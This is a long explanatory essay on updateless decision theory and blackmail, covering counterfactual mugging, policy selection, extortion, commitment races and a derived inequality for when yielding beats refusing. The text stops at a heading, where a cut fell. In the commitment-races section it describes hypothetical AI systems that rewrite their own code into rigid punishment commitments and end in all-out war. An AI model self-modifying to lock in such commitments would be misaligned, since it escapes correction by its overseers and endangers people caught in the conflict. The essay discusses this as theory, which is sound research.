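# When updateless decision theory yields to threats: the calculation, the prior and the ex ante justification

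## Updateless decision theory and the puzzle about threats

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses a policy, a rule assigning an act to every observation it might make, and sticks to that policy whatever it observes. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, the probabilities it held before seeing any evidence. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion took place. The theory grew out of puzzles, including blackmail, about agents whose choices others can predict. A blackmailer who can foresee that you won't pay has little reason to threaten you, so an agent that refuses as a matter of policy may never be threatened.

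UDT only partly deserves its reputation for making agents immune to blackmail, because a UDT agent pays some threateners under some priors. The same rule determines when the agent refuses and when it pays, and it is easiest to understand by comparing it with the ordinary way of choosing that it replaces.

### Choosing after the evidence is in

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

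EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

Here a is the act, w runs over the possible worlds (the ways things might turn out to be), and U(a, w) is the utility of doing a in w. Buying a $5 ticket that pays $30 with probability one third has an expected value of $5 after subtracting the price. Measuring utility in dollars keeps the sums simple, but it assumes that each further dollar matters as much as the last, which is false of most people.

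An updateful agent puts its latest probabilities into the formula, which is the usual approach. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) describes the standard recipe, in which the agent starts with a prior, uses the data to turn it into a posterior (the probabilities after taking the evidence into account), calculates the expected utility of every available act using the posterior, and chooses the best one. For example, someone who thought rain was 20% likely at breakfast but sees black clouds at noon uses the higher, updated probability to decide whether to take an umbrella.

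Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two leading theories, are both updateful. They part company over what it means to suppose that one does something. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe EDT as conditioning on the act: the agent asks how well things go, on average, in the worlds where it does a. Under CDT the agent intervenes instead. It takes a causal model of its situation, cuts the links that run into its act from earlier causes, sets the act to a, and follows the effects forward. With o for what the agent has observed and do(a) for the intervention, the two rules are:

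EDT: maximise E[U | a, o]

CDT: maximise E[U | do(a), o]

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. A CDT agent reasons that its act can't causally affect the other program, so it assigns the same probability p to the other's cooperating whether it cooperates or defects. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. An EDT agent that knows its twin will match it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

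### Counterfactual mugging

In other cases CDT and EDT agree, and arguably both go wrong. The best known comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what you would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100 and gives nothing back. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether you would have paid on heads and, if so, gives you $1,000. (Nesov's version reverses the sides of the coin and has a $10,000 prize.) The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks you for the $100.

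Before the toss the sum is easy. An agent that would pay can expect

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450

and an agent that would refuse can expect nothing. Anyone with the chance to bind themselves in advance should take it. But once the coin shows heads, an updateful agent gives the tails world a probability of zero. Paying now means losing $100 and refusing means losing nothing, so it refuses. Nesov also blocked the obvious escape, which is to sign a contract beforehand: you learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

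An agent lacks dynamic consistency if it would gladly have committed itself to an act but doesn't do it when the time comes. According to LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory*, an EDT agent will agree to pay at any point before it sees the coin. A CDT agent will agree only if the offer comes before Omega scans it to make the prediction, because nothing it does after the scan can cause the prediction to change. Under either theory, an agent can still end up paying if it gives some probability to being the simulation inside Omega's prediction, since its choice might then earn the $1,000.

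Whether refusing to pay is a mistake depends on whether you judge it ex ante or ex post. Paying is better by $450 ex ante, by the prior, but worse by $100 ex post, given what you know once the coin has landed. Both figures are correct, and why someone who already knows how the coin fell should act on the first is a separate, hard question.

### Dai's rule

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed leaving out the updating. The agent is a decision algorithm S, which receives a string X holding all its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. The world is a program, or one of several candidate programs, that contains S as a subroutine. The value that S returns on X determines what happens wherever S runs on X, as well as the result of any other computation that has to match S, such as an accurate prediction of it. The agent therefore estimates how all the candidate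 programs would run if S returned Y on X, and picks the Y with the highest expected utility. The post appeared on 13 August 2009 and, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, did not yet use the name "updateless".

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out in full. With x for the observation, a for the act and E for a complete history of how the candidate worlds run, the agent maximises:

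UDT 1.0: EUₓ(a) = Σ M(x, a, E) × U(E)

M(x, a, E) is the probability that history E would come about if the algorithm responded to x with a. This looks a lot like EDT, but here x appears only as the input to which a is the response. The agent never throws out the worlds in which it doesn't see x.

In counterfactual mugging, x is the sight of heads together with Omega's request. If the algorithm responds to x by paying, half the weight falls on losing $100 and half on gaining $1,000, for a total of $450. If it responds by refusing, the total is zero. So the agent pays, even though it sees that the coin landed heads. Omega needn't be infallible. If it predicts correctly with probability q, whatever the agent's response would be, paying is worth 500q − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 500(1 − q) dollars, so paying is better when q is above 0.55.

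A UDT agent still uses what it observes. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. A program draws them one at a time and scores S on the probability S gives to red before each draw. The best responses are the ordinary Bayesian probabilities, for example one half at the start and four ninths after one red ball has been drawn. This is because each record of past draws is a different input, and the prediction S makes after one record doesn't affect its score after another. Updateful and updateless agents of otherwise similar design behave differently only where a response to one observation affects worlds in which the agent observes something else. This usually happens when the agent's response is predicted, and threats often involve such predictions.

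M is the weak spot in the formula. Dai called it a "mathematical intuition" and left its construction as an open problem, since nobody had a general account of what would follow if a fixed algorithm returned something other than its actual output. The description of most threat cases supplies the missing information, including what the predictor would conclude about an agent that yields and about one that doesn't.

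### From acts to policies

In February 2010 Dai published a correction to UDT 1.0, which picks the best response to the observation at hand. An agent that chooses one response at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. In a simple example from LessWrong, the agent sees how another coin lands and chooses between $10 and $20. Someone simulates what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays it nothing if the two choices differ.

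The agent should take the $20 on both sides. But a UDT 1.0 agent that has seen heads must guess what it would do on tails. If it assigns probability r to choosing $10 there, and this guess stays the same whichever sum it takes now, then taking $10 is worth 10r and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − r). It therefore takes $10 whenever r exceeds two thirds. The same reasoning applies on tails, so an agent with such a pessimistic guess takes $10 on both sides, as it expected.

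The repair is to choose the whole policy at once. For every function f from observations to acts, the agent computes

UDT 1.1: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and then does whatever the best f assigns to what it sees. In the example there are four policies. Taking $10 on both sides earns $10, taking $20 on both sides earns $20, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so the agent takes the $20. As McAllister points out, this calculation doesn't depend on any input, and an agent that remembers the result need never repeat it. UDT 1.1 is the version that matters for threats, where the things to compare are a policy of yielding (meeting the demand when threatened) and a policy of refusing.

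Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to UDT. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) tell the agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would yield the best outcome. In both theories, a prediction depends on the same computation as the act it predicts. But according to Soares on the LessWrong page, Dai does not endorse FDT's reasoning with causal graphs and hopes for something closer to evidential conditioning.

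### Refusing one threat and paying another

Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which choosing by policy does very well. A rich agent that trades on the stock market faces a researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires over $100 million within a day. He won't release the virus unless he is quite sure the agent will pay.

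Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because it would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus. An agent with a policy of yielding therefore loses $100 million, while one with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus. UDT therefore recommends refusing, and would still do so if the agent somehow found that the virus had been released.

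This result depends as much on the researcher's caution as on the theory. If he releases the virus on everyone, whether or not they would pay, then yielding costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. These figures are the same whether the agent uses its prior or its posterior, so a UDT agent pays. If the agent is unsure which sort of researcher it faces, whether it pays depends on how probable each sort is and how much each can take away.

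People who carry out threats that hurt themselves are not always foolish by UDT's standard either, because the reasoning that protects the target of a threat is also available to the person making it. In an example from LessWrong, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. CDT recommends letting it go, since revenge would now do her more harm than good. UDT can recommend taking revenge, provided that Bob was unlikely to steal from someone who would carry out the threat, because then Alice would seldom have to do so.

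Even more strangely, a UDT agent can give in to a threat that would be carried out only in a world it knows it isn't in. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays for the sake of a reward in such a world, but a punishment would work equally well. Suppose that on tails Omega takes $1,000 from anyone who would have refused to pay on heads. A policy of paying is then worth −$50 and a policy of refusing is worth −$500, the same $450 gap as with the reward. The agent therefore hands over its $100 when it sees heads, even though Omega punishes refusal only on tails.

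How far this goes depends on the prior. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined a rival being, No-mega, who never asks for anything and rewards people who would have refused Omega. If the prize stays at $1,000 and the agent gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth 450(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000p, so the agent should adopt the policy of paying only if p is below about 31%. Another commenter objected that once Omega is standing in front of you, No-mega has almost no chance of existing. This objection updates on meeting Omega, whereas under UDT the No-mega worlds keep whatever weight the prior gave them. UDT doesn't supply that weight; cousin_it (2010) wrote in the discussion below *Another attempt to explain UDT* that it "can run on top of any prior".

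The puzzle is that the same reasoning can make an agent refuse a blackmailer who predicts its behavior and pay other threateners, including some it will never meet. It is therefore too simple to say either that UDT agents don't give in to blackmail or that anyone who invents a distant threat can manipulate them.

Working out the verdict in a particular case starts with who is making the threat and whether it depends on what the agent would do. Given those facts and a prior, one can calculate whether yielding beats refusing, taking into account threateners in worlds the agent never visits. The result depends heavily on the prior, so the next questions are which prior the agent should have and then whether a verdict reached under it should still guide an agent who has since learned better. Revised theories, which let the agent amend its prior or limit what the prior can require, come last because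 the earlier steps show what they would need to fix.

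## Describing the threat: who is threatening, and what the threat depends on

UDT 1.1 compares policies by what would happen under each, so its verdict on a threat is only as reliable as the description of the situation. That description lists the possible worlds, the observations the agent might make in them, and the agent's policies. It must also specify what the threatener does in each world under each policy. A story about blackmail can easily leave this last part vague, and many disagreements about what UDT recommends come from different assumptions about it.

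### Donald and Stormy

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a simple example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is considering blackmail. Donald could pay her hush money, or refuse and expose her. Exposing her would also make his indiscretion public, so both would suffer, and Donald would lose more than the hush money. Stormy knows this, so blackmail is in her interest. If Donald were the sort of person who would expose her anyway, and she knew it, she would leave him alone.

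Schwarz is criticising FDT, but the case works the same way for UDT. Donald can observe a demand or no demand. He has nothing to decide unless a demand arrives, so his policy is simply to yield or to refuse when one does. Suppose that Stormy is a good but fallible judge of character. There are then two worlds to consider, and her conduct in each depends on his policy:

| | Donald's policy is to yield | Donald's policy is to refuse |
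|---|---|---|
| Stormy reads him correctly | She demands money and he pays | She makes no demand |
| Stormy misreads him | She makes no demand | She demands money, he exposes her, and both suffer |

The bottom right cell explains how someone with a policy of refusing can ever receive a demand. Schwarz deliberately allows for this by making his blackmailer extremely reliable but not infallible. He also stipulates that the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing can't serve as a signal to future blackmailers.

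Once the demand arrives, an updateful Donald discards the two cells in which Stormy makes no demand. He then compares only payment with exposure, so he pays. If he follows UDT, he keeps all four cells, including the one in which she makes no demand because his policy is to refuse. Whether that cell outweighs the one below it depends on how often she misreads people and how much he stands to lose.

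Schwarz thinks the updateful answer is obviously right. In his starkest version, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He calls it insane to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, because you already have been and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He accepts that blackmailers would target known FDT agents less often, and that an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider this.

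But the engineer could get the same protection another way. If Donald were proud enough to prefer taking Stormy down with him, then refusing would be his best act even by CDT's standard, and even after the demand had arrived. Stormy needn't care whether he refuses out of pride or because of his decision theory. What matters to her is what he would do, and this is why the columns of the table are policies and not theories. (Whether a UDT agent without such pride has good reason to go through with its refusal is a separate question, about the ex ante justification.)

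The list of policies should also cover every role the agent might occupy. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* shows what can go wrong otherwise, though its example involves no threats. Someone copies an agent, makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, and has them play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, the guard gets 4 and the inmate gets 3. If both defect, the guard gets 0 and the inmate gets −1. FDT's published formula has much the same flaw that Dai corrected in UDT 1.0, so each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own, and both defect. They would cooperate if they used a single policy for both roles, and according to a correction to the post, FDT can be repaired in the same way.

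In a blackmail case, the two roles could be the person who knows a secret and the person whose secret it is. Suppose an agent faces its own copy and is equally likely to be in either role. On average, it gains nothing from hush money paid between the copies, but it loses from every threat that one copy carries out against the other.

### Threats and offers

An early commenter on LessWrong thought it obvious that one should ignore blackmail but respond to positive-sum trades (those that leave both sides better off). The commenter wasn't sure how to derive this rule, because the derivation relied on parts of UDT, and of Yudkowsky's related timeless decision theory, that nobody had yet worked out. A derivation would need a way to tell threats from offers.

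Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, tries to separate them by comparing outcomes. The extorter can leave things at the default or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong counts this as extortion if four conditions hold:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
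- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down, and worse than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

The last condition rules out ordinary hard bargaining. A seller who threatens to walk away unless you raise your bid would only leave you where you started.

Whether an act counts as a threat now depends on the default, and the parties often disagree about what that is. In Armstrong's example of the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be no nuclear missiles in Cuba. For the Soviets, the default was that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. The default can also be unclear in a single case. A photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has of them seems to be blackmailing them. This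 is less clear if the couple just happened to walk into a shot of someone else, or if he never looks for couples but only photographers who work near popular trysting spots can stay in business.

A more useful baseline for decision theory is what the other party would do if nothing could influence the agent's policy. Suppose your neighbour plays loud music and will turn it down for $10. He is making an offer if he loves the music and would play it anyway, and a threat if he plays it so that people will pay him to stop. In both cases you can put up with the noise or pay $10 for silence, but only in the second would a reputation for never paying have prevented the noise.

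In *Semi open thread blackmail*, a buyer who much prefers black agrees to purchase a car but leaves the colour out of the contract, because black paint costs £1 and green costs £150. The seller then commits to painting the car green, at a large loss, unless the buyer pays another £10. This is a threat because the seller would use black if he thought the buyer couldn't respond. If green had been the cheaper paint, the seller would have used it anyway, and black for an extra £10 would have been an offer.

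*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* raises a serious difficulty for any approach of this kind. Once someone has made a threat, the default can no longer happen, so we can't infer it from the payoffs of the outcomes that are still possible. If the default is that your car gets blown up, not blowing it up becomes a charitable gift. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be the word we use when a mental process we don't understand has already led us to conclude that we shouldn't cooperate. If so, a rule of ignoring blackmail relies mostly on intuition to identify what counts as blackmail.

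A UDT agent doesn't need the word "threat". It only needs to know what the threatener would do under each policy the agent might adopt. It can then check whether it would do better if the other party expected it to refuse (as with a typical threat) or to accept (as with a typical offer). In many cases the early commenter's rule follows from this comparison and doesn't have to be assumed. But the rule can fail. If someone is going to hit you whatever they expect you to do, paying a little to make them hit less hard may be a good trade.

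### Threateners who don't respond

A responsive threatener predicts the agent's policy and makes the threat only if the agent would yield. An unconditional threatener makes the threat whatever the agent's policy, and carries it out if the agent refuses. Some cases are mixed, such as a bluffer who threatens everyone but does nothing to those who refuse.

Unconditional threateners seem odd, because they lose something by punishing a refuser and gain no money from it. Some of them are making a mistake. A threatener who can't tell refusers from yielders has to treat them alike. He may prefer to threaten only people who will pay, but his conduct doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the agent can treat him as unconditional.

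Other threateners might value the punishment itself. Yudkowsky, as quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), holds that a rational agent should never do worse than a rock. A rock doesn't respond to threats, and an agent can easily do the same. But he makes an exception for opponents who want to punish a particular decision algorithm and will accept a loss to do it. Schwarz uses the same possibility to argue against FDT, imagining someone who offers CDT agents great options and FDT agents only bad and worse ones.

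Punitive values also make the baseline hard to define. If a man already enjoys hurting people, his offer to stop for a fee really is an offer. This gives a would-be extortionist a reason to cultivate a taste for cruelty, so that his threats count as offers. The agent must then ask whether the extortionist would have acquired the taste if he had expected agents like this one to refuse. If not, he is a responsive threatener, and acquiring the taste was his response. A commenter on LessWrong noted that there is no limit to how far back this question may have to go.

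A threatener might also have an audience. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one of them resists, the extorter might be glad to burn down that person's shop, because this keeps the other nineteen paying. He might even prefer one open refusal to twenty grudging partial payments. Making it clear that he never gives in doesn't protect the resister, because the extorter is acting to influence the other targets.

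Armstrong finds that the result depends on how many extorters and targets there are. With one of each, there are no onlookers, so the extorter gains nothing by punishing a target who is committed to refusing. With many extorters and one target, as when a government refuses to negotiate with terrorists, the target has an audience, and resisting is worth a large loss because yielding would encourage the other extorters. With many on both sides, Armstrong thinks that several stable patterns are possible and that which one arises will depend on contingent facts.

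### How many yielders a threatener needs

Suppose that a threatener commits to threatening everyone and punishing every refusal. He gains g from each target who yields and loses k on each who refuses. If a share y of the targets yield, his average gain per target is

y × g − (1 − y) × k

If he makes no threats, he gets nothing. So the commitment is worth making only if

y > k / (k + g)

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. With k at 500 and g at 1,000, Alice should commit to this threat against people in general only if more than a third of them would pay. Bob's $10,000 isn't part of this condition, and it matters to Alice only because people with more to lose may be more willing to pay.

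Whether Alice profits from making threats also depends on how well she can predict who would pay. Suppose that only 10% of people would pay. If she threatens everyone, she loses $350 per target on average. Now suppose she has a test that identifies yielders and refusers correctly 95% of the time. About 68% of the people it marks as yielders would pay, which is well above the required third, but fewer than 1% of those it marks as refusers would. She should therefore threaten only the people it marks as yielders. The test makes her a responsive threatener, although she will still threaten one refuser in twenty by mistake.

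An audience lowers k. If pressing the button once persuades even one onlooker to pay $1,000 instead of refusing, Alice spends $500 and gains at least $1,000. Refusals then cost her nothing overall, so she can profitably threaten people who she knows will refuse.

One person's policy barely changes y, but a UDT agent's choice also determines what everyone running the same algorithm does. Suppose that a quarter of the population always pays, a fifth runs the same algorithm as Bob, and everyone else refuses. Alice's threat is profitable if Bob's algorithm yields, because 45% of people then pay, but not if it refuses, because only 25% do. A threatener who can't tell individuals apart may still respond to the policy that many of them share.

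All this assumes that Alice knows y. In practice she must estimate it, and she may have a reason to commit herself before her estimate is good.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, starts with agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than is usual in ethics. He describes them as cowards because they give in to credible threats, however maliciously these were set up, unless they are worried enough about their reputation. He also describes them as bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate.

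If two such agents meet, each wants the other to adapt to its commitments. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash.

A commitment can come "first" without being made earlier in time. In Kokotajlo's account, agents learn about one another while making their own choices, and each submits to the commitments it has learned about. An agent that works out by thought alone that its opponent has committed is like a driver who sees the other driver's steering wheel fly out of the window. In 2024, Martín Soto pointed out that even thinking about a game's basic incentives can reveal something about the other player's strategy. If the agent then adapts to what it has learned, a player who foresaw this could have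 exploited the agent.

So agents are tempted to commit before thinking very much. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making a batch of commitments at once, and he thinks consequentialists have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. Alice might guess that 60% of people would pay, bind herself to the threat, and only then look into what Bob is like. By her own estimate this was a good bet. But if Bob turns out to be a refuser, she will press the button anyway, so she has become an unconditional threatener even though she is a perfectly calculating agent.

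It is worse when both sides do this. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for dividing a benefit. The first maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the second gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. The systems meet many years later, find that their definitions of bullying differ slightly, and are locked into all-out war.

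One objection is that the agents would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early also makes them commit while they are still ignorant, so they might not be as wise at that moment as we are when we look at the example. Another objection is that people seldom make or carry out brutal threats. He answers that a person usually can't make a lifelong commitment on a whim, while an AI might only have to change its code. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

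### Can capable agents stay out of the race?

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that these races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who appears committed. His example is the Ultimatum Game, in which two players get to divide $10 only if they agree on the split. Suppose you think $5 each is fair, and the other player has committed to taking $6 or leaving you both with nothing. You should agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, which is the amount they would have received by asking for the fair share. The timing of the commitment makes no difference. Anyone who knows that you follow this rule has nothing to gain from demanding more.

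He also denied that an updateless agent needs to stay ignorant. Such an agent can learn whatever it likes and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his description of agents as scared of information had been a caricature. He answered that the difficulty is deciding which information should affect the agent's later acts. Letting an act depend on what the other side does helps the agent avoid a crash, but may also invite exploitation. No rule settles this for every prior, so agents with different priors will adopt different policies, which can clash.

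The Ultimatum Game illustrates the losses from a clash. Suppose the other player sincerely believes that $6 is their fair share. You agree slightly less than five times in six, so about one time in six you both get nothing. The other player averages just under $5 and you average about $3.33. This is wasteful, but far less destructive than Kokotajlo's war. If the other player has also vowed to punish refusals, however, you suffer the punishment each time you refuse, and there may be no limit to how much it harms you.

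Soto doubts that greater intelligence will make the problem disappear. A good enough AI can be confident of beating any human at Go, but not of beating a copy of itself, because the opponent improves at the same rate. He thinks bargaining may be similar, with each side getting better both at cooperating and at getting a bit more for itself. The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) had argued that resisting such influence is easy if you don't simulate the other side until you have committed yourself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and kept only the weaker claim that the solution could stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster.

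Yudkowsky's rule protects an agent from responsive threateners, who take the rule into account before committing. But the worry was about threateners who commit without taking it into account. Soto seems to be right on this point, since nothing in the rule prevents such threateners from existing. Yudkowsky later agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution ought to have. Dai, who had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

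Early committers may still be rare. Kokotajlo notes that if many potential victims have defences against exploitation, aggressive commitments waste resources and start fights, which is a reason not to make them. A UDT agent that describes its situation accurately should therefore include some worlds in which a threatener committed before considering anyone like the agent, and its prior determines how much weight they get.

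## Calculating when yielding beats refusing

A reputation for refusing gives no protection against an unconditional threatener. If worlds containing such threateners have enough weight in a UDT agent's prior, the agent yields. Comparing the average losses from yielding and refusing, both weighted by the prior, shows how much weight is enough. Except where a source is named, the formulas below are this report's own derivations from the UDT 1.1 rule, though a published example agrees with the main one.

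### The yielding inequality

Let q be the prior probability of a world with an unconditional threatener, and r that of a world with a responsive one. We assume for now that the responsive threatener predicts the agent perfectly. In the remaining worlds, nobody threatens the agent under either policy. The agent loses d if it yields to a threat and H if it refuses, where H is greater than d, since otherwise even an updateful agent would refuse.

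| World | Prior probability | Loss if the policy is to yield | Loss if the policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional threatener | q | d | H |
| Responsive threatener | r | d | 0 |
| No threatener | 1 − q − r | 0 | 0 |

On average, a policy of yielding loses (q + r)d and a policy of refusing loses qH. UDT therefore yields when qH is greater than (q + r)d, or in other words when

q / (q + r) > d / H

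The left side is the share of possible threateners who are unconditional, and the right side is the loss from yielding as a fraction of the harm. If the threatener demands a tenth of what he could destroy, the agent should yield when more than a tenth of possible threateners are unconditional.

When r is zero, the left side is 1 and the agent always yields. According to a comment under *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, UDT and FDT likewise swerve by default to avoid a boulder if its arrival has nothing to do with the agent's decision theory. When q is zero, the agent refuses however small the demand is, so it would not have paid the cautious researcher with the virus even $1.

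Worlds without a threatener add nothing to either total, so only the ratio of q to r matters. Suppose q is 0.001, r is 0.004, d is 1 and H is 10. The agent has a one in a thousand chance of meeting an unconditional threatener, but a fifth of possible threateners are of that kind. The agent loses 0.005 on average with a policy of yielding and 0.01 with a policy of refusing, so it should yield.

Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too, which can make the threat hard to believe. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed ways to make threats more believable, such as binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, or appearing irrational. If an unconditional threatener punishes only a fraction c of refusals, the expected loss from refusing is qcH and the right side of the inequality becomes d/(cH). For an agent that thinks half of these threats are bluffs,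 the share of unconditional threateners needed to justify yielding therefore doubles.

The agent also sees how much the threatener demands, so its policy can depend on the amount. Suppose q is 0.2, r is 0.8 and H is 10, and unconditional threateners always demand 1. If everyone demanded 2, paying and refusing would lose the same amount on average. The agent still does better to pay 1 and refuse anything more. If its policy were to pay anything up to 2, responsive threateners would demand 2, and its average loss would rise from 1 to 1.8.

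### Chicken with a crazy predictor

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, work through a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. Alice sees whether he dares or swerves before choosing. A normal predictor foresees her policy and makes the best reply to it, so he dares if she would swerve in response, and swerves if she would dare back. A crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is.

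Alice does best, with a utility of 0, if she dares and he swerves. Swerving in front of a daring predictor is worth −1 and a crash is worth −10. She should obviously dare if he swerves, so the only real question is how to respond if he dares. With p as the prior probability that he is crazy, her two serious policies are worth

always dare: −10p

swerve only if he dares: −1

and she should adopt the policy of swerving if p is above 1/10. The predictor's daring is the threat in this game, so d is 1, H is 10, q is p and r is 1 − p. The yielding inequality then becomes p > 1/10, as it should.

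Suppose that p is 0.2. If Alice's policy is to swerve, she loses 1 in every world. In 80% of them the predictor is normal and dares only because he knows she will swerve, so most of her losses come from threats that her own policy invites. She would still be wrong to change it. Daring would save her 1 in the normal worlds but lose her another 9 in the crazy ones, for an average loss of 2. She can't dare against only the normal predictor, because the two types look the same when they dare.

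Now suppose p is 0.05. Daring loses 0.5 on average and swerving still loses 1, so Alice dares. In 95% of worlds the predictor swerves and she loses nothing. In the other 5% he dares, and she can infer that he is crazy, because a normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved. She still dares and crashes, even though she knows that daring loses 10 and swerving loses only 1.

An updateful agent would swerve in both cases because, once the predictor has dared, swerving loses 1 and daring loses 10 whichever type he is. It therefore loses 1 at any value of p, the same as a UDT agent when p is 0.2. When p is 0.05, it loses twice as much on average as the UDT agent, although it never crashes.

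In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that advanced AIs won't necessarily avoid conflict just because it leaves every party worse off ex post. If they are uncertain about each other, and their preferences or priors are extreme enough, they might find the risk worth taking ex ante. Alice's prior needn't be very extreme, since she does better ex ante by daring whenever her probability p of meeting the crazy type is below 10%. At p = 0.09, she expects to lose 0.9 by daring and 1 by swerving, so the choice hardly matters ex ante, but it still determines whether she crashes if she meets the crazy type.

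All of this assumes that Alice has considered the crazy type from the start. Macé and colleagues are mainly interested in the case where she discovers it mid-game, which requires a revised theory.

### Threateners who make mistakes

Suppose that a responsive threatener predicts correctly with probability a, whichever policy the agent has. He now threatens a refuser by mistake with probability 1 − a, and overlooks a yielder just as often. The average losses become

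refuse: qH + r(1 − a)H

yield: qd + rad

Macé and colleagues class a predictor who dares because he wrongly expects Alice to swerve as one of the crazy types. Something similar works here. Provided that a is at least one half, the fallible threatener is equivalent to a lottery over three infallible characters. With probability 1 − a he threatens everyone, with probability 1 − a he threatens nobody, and with the remaining probability, 2a − 1, he threatens only yielders. Refusers then face a threat with probability 1 − a and yielders with probability a, as required. So the inequality keeps its form, with the mistaken threats added to the unconditional ones:

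(q + r(1 − a)) / (q + ra) > d / H

Small imperfections can therefore add up to a different verdict. Here H is 10, d is 1, and every world contains a threatener:

| Case | Refusing loses | Yielding loses | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% unconditional, perfect prediction | 0.5 | 1 | Refuse |
| None unconditional, 95% accuracy | 0.5 | 0.95 | Refuse |
| 5% unconditional, 95% accuracy | 0.975 | 0.9525 | Yield |

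Unconditional threateners and prediction errors together justify paying here, though neither would alone, so considering them separately would lead to the wrong advice to refuse. With these stakes, refusing is the better policy only if the predictor's accuracy is above 90.9% when no threateners are unconditional, above about 95.2% when 5% are, and above about 98% when 8% are. When 10% are, refusing isn't better even if the predictor is perfect.

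Yudkowsky and Soares give an example with prediction errors but no unconditional threateners. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her target $1,000,000 each, unless the target wires her $1,000 within a day. Like the researcher with the virus, she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay. Their calculation assumes that she always blackmails people who would pay, and that she mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even with the letter in its hand and the knowledge that she has misjudged it. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and the agent would pay. (The paper prints the higher rate as 0.011%, apparently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

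When the harm is this much larger than the demand, whether to pay depends almost entirely on how often the threatener threatens refusers by mistake. If the blackmailer overlooked half of the people who would pay but never blackmailed anyone who wouldn't, the agent should refuse despite her many mistakes. If she were right about 99% of payers and 99% of refusers, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, and the agent should pay.

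This also affects Schwarz's example of escaping ruin by paying $1. He calls the blackmailer extremely reliable but gives no figure. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1 million, a policy of refusing is better only if the blackmailer threatens refusers by mistake less than about once in a million times and unconditional blackmailers are just as rare. At 99.9% accuracy, refusing would cost $1,000 on average, so UDT would recommend paying, as Schwarz does. He would still object to refusing a more accurate blackmailer, but he and UDT disagree only if the blackmailer predicts far better than "extremely reliable" would normally suggest.

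### Yielding at random

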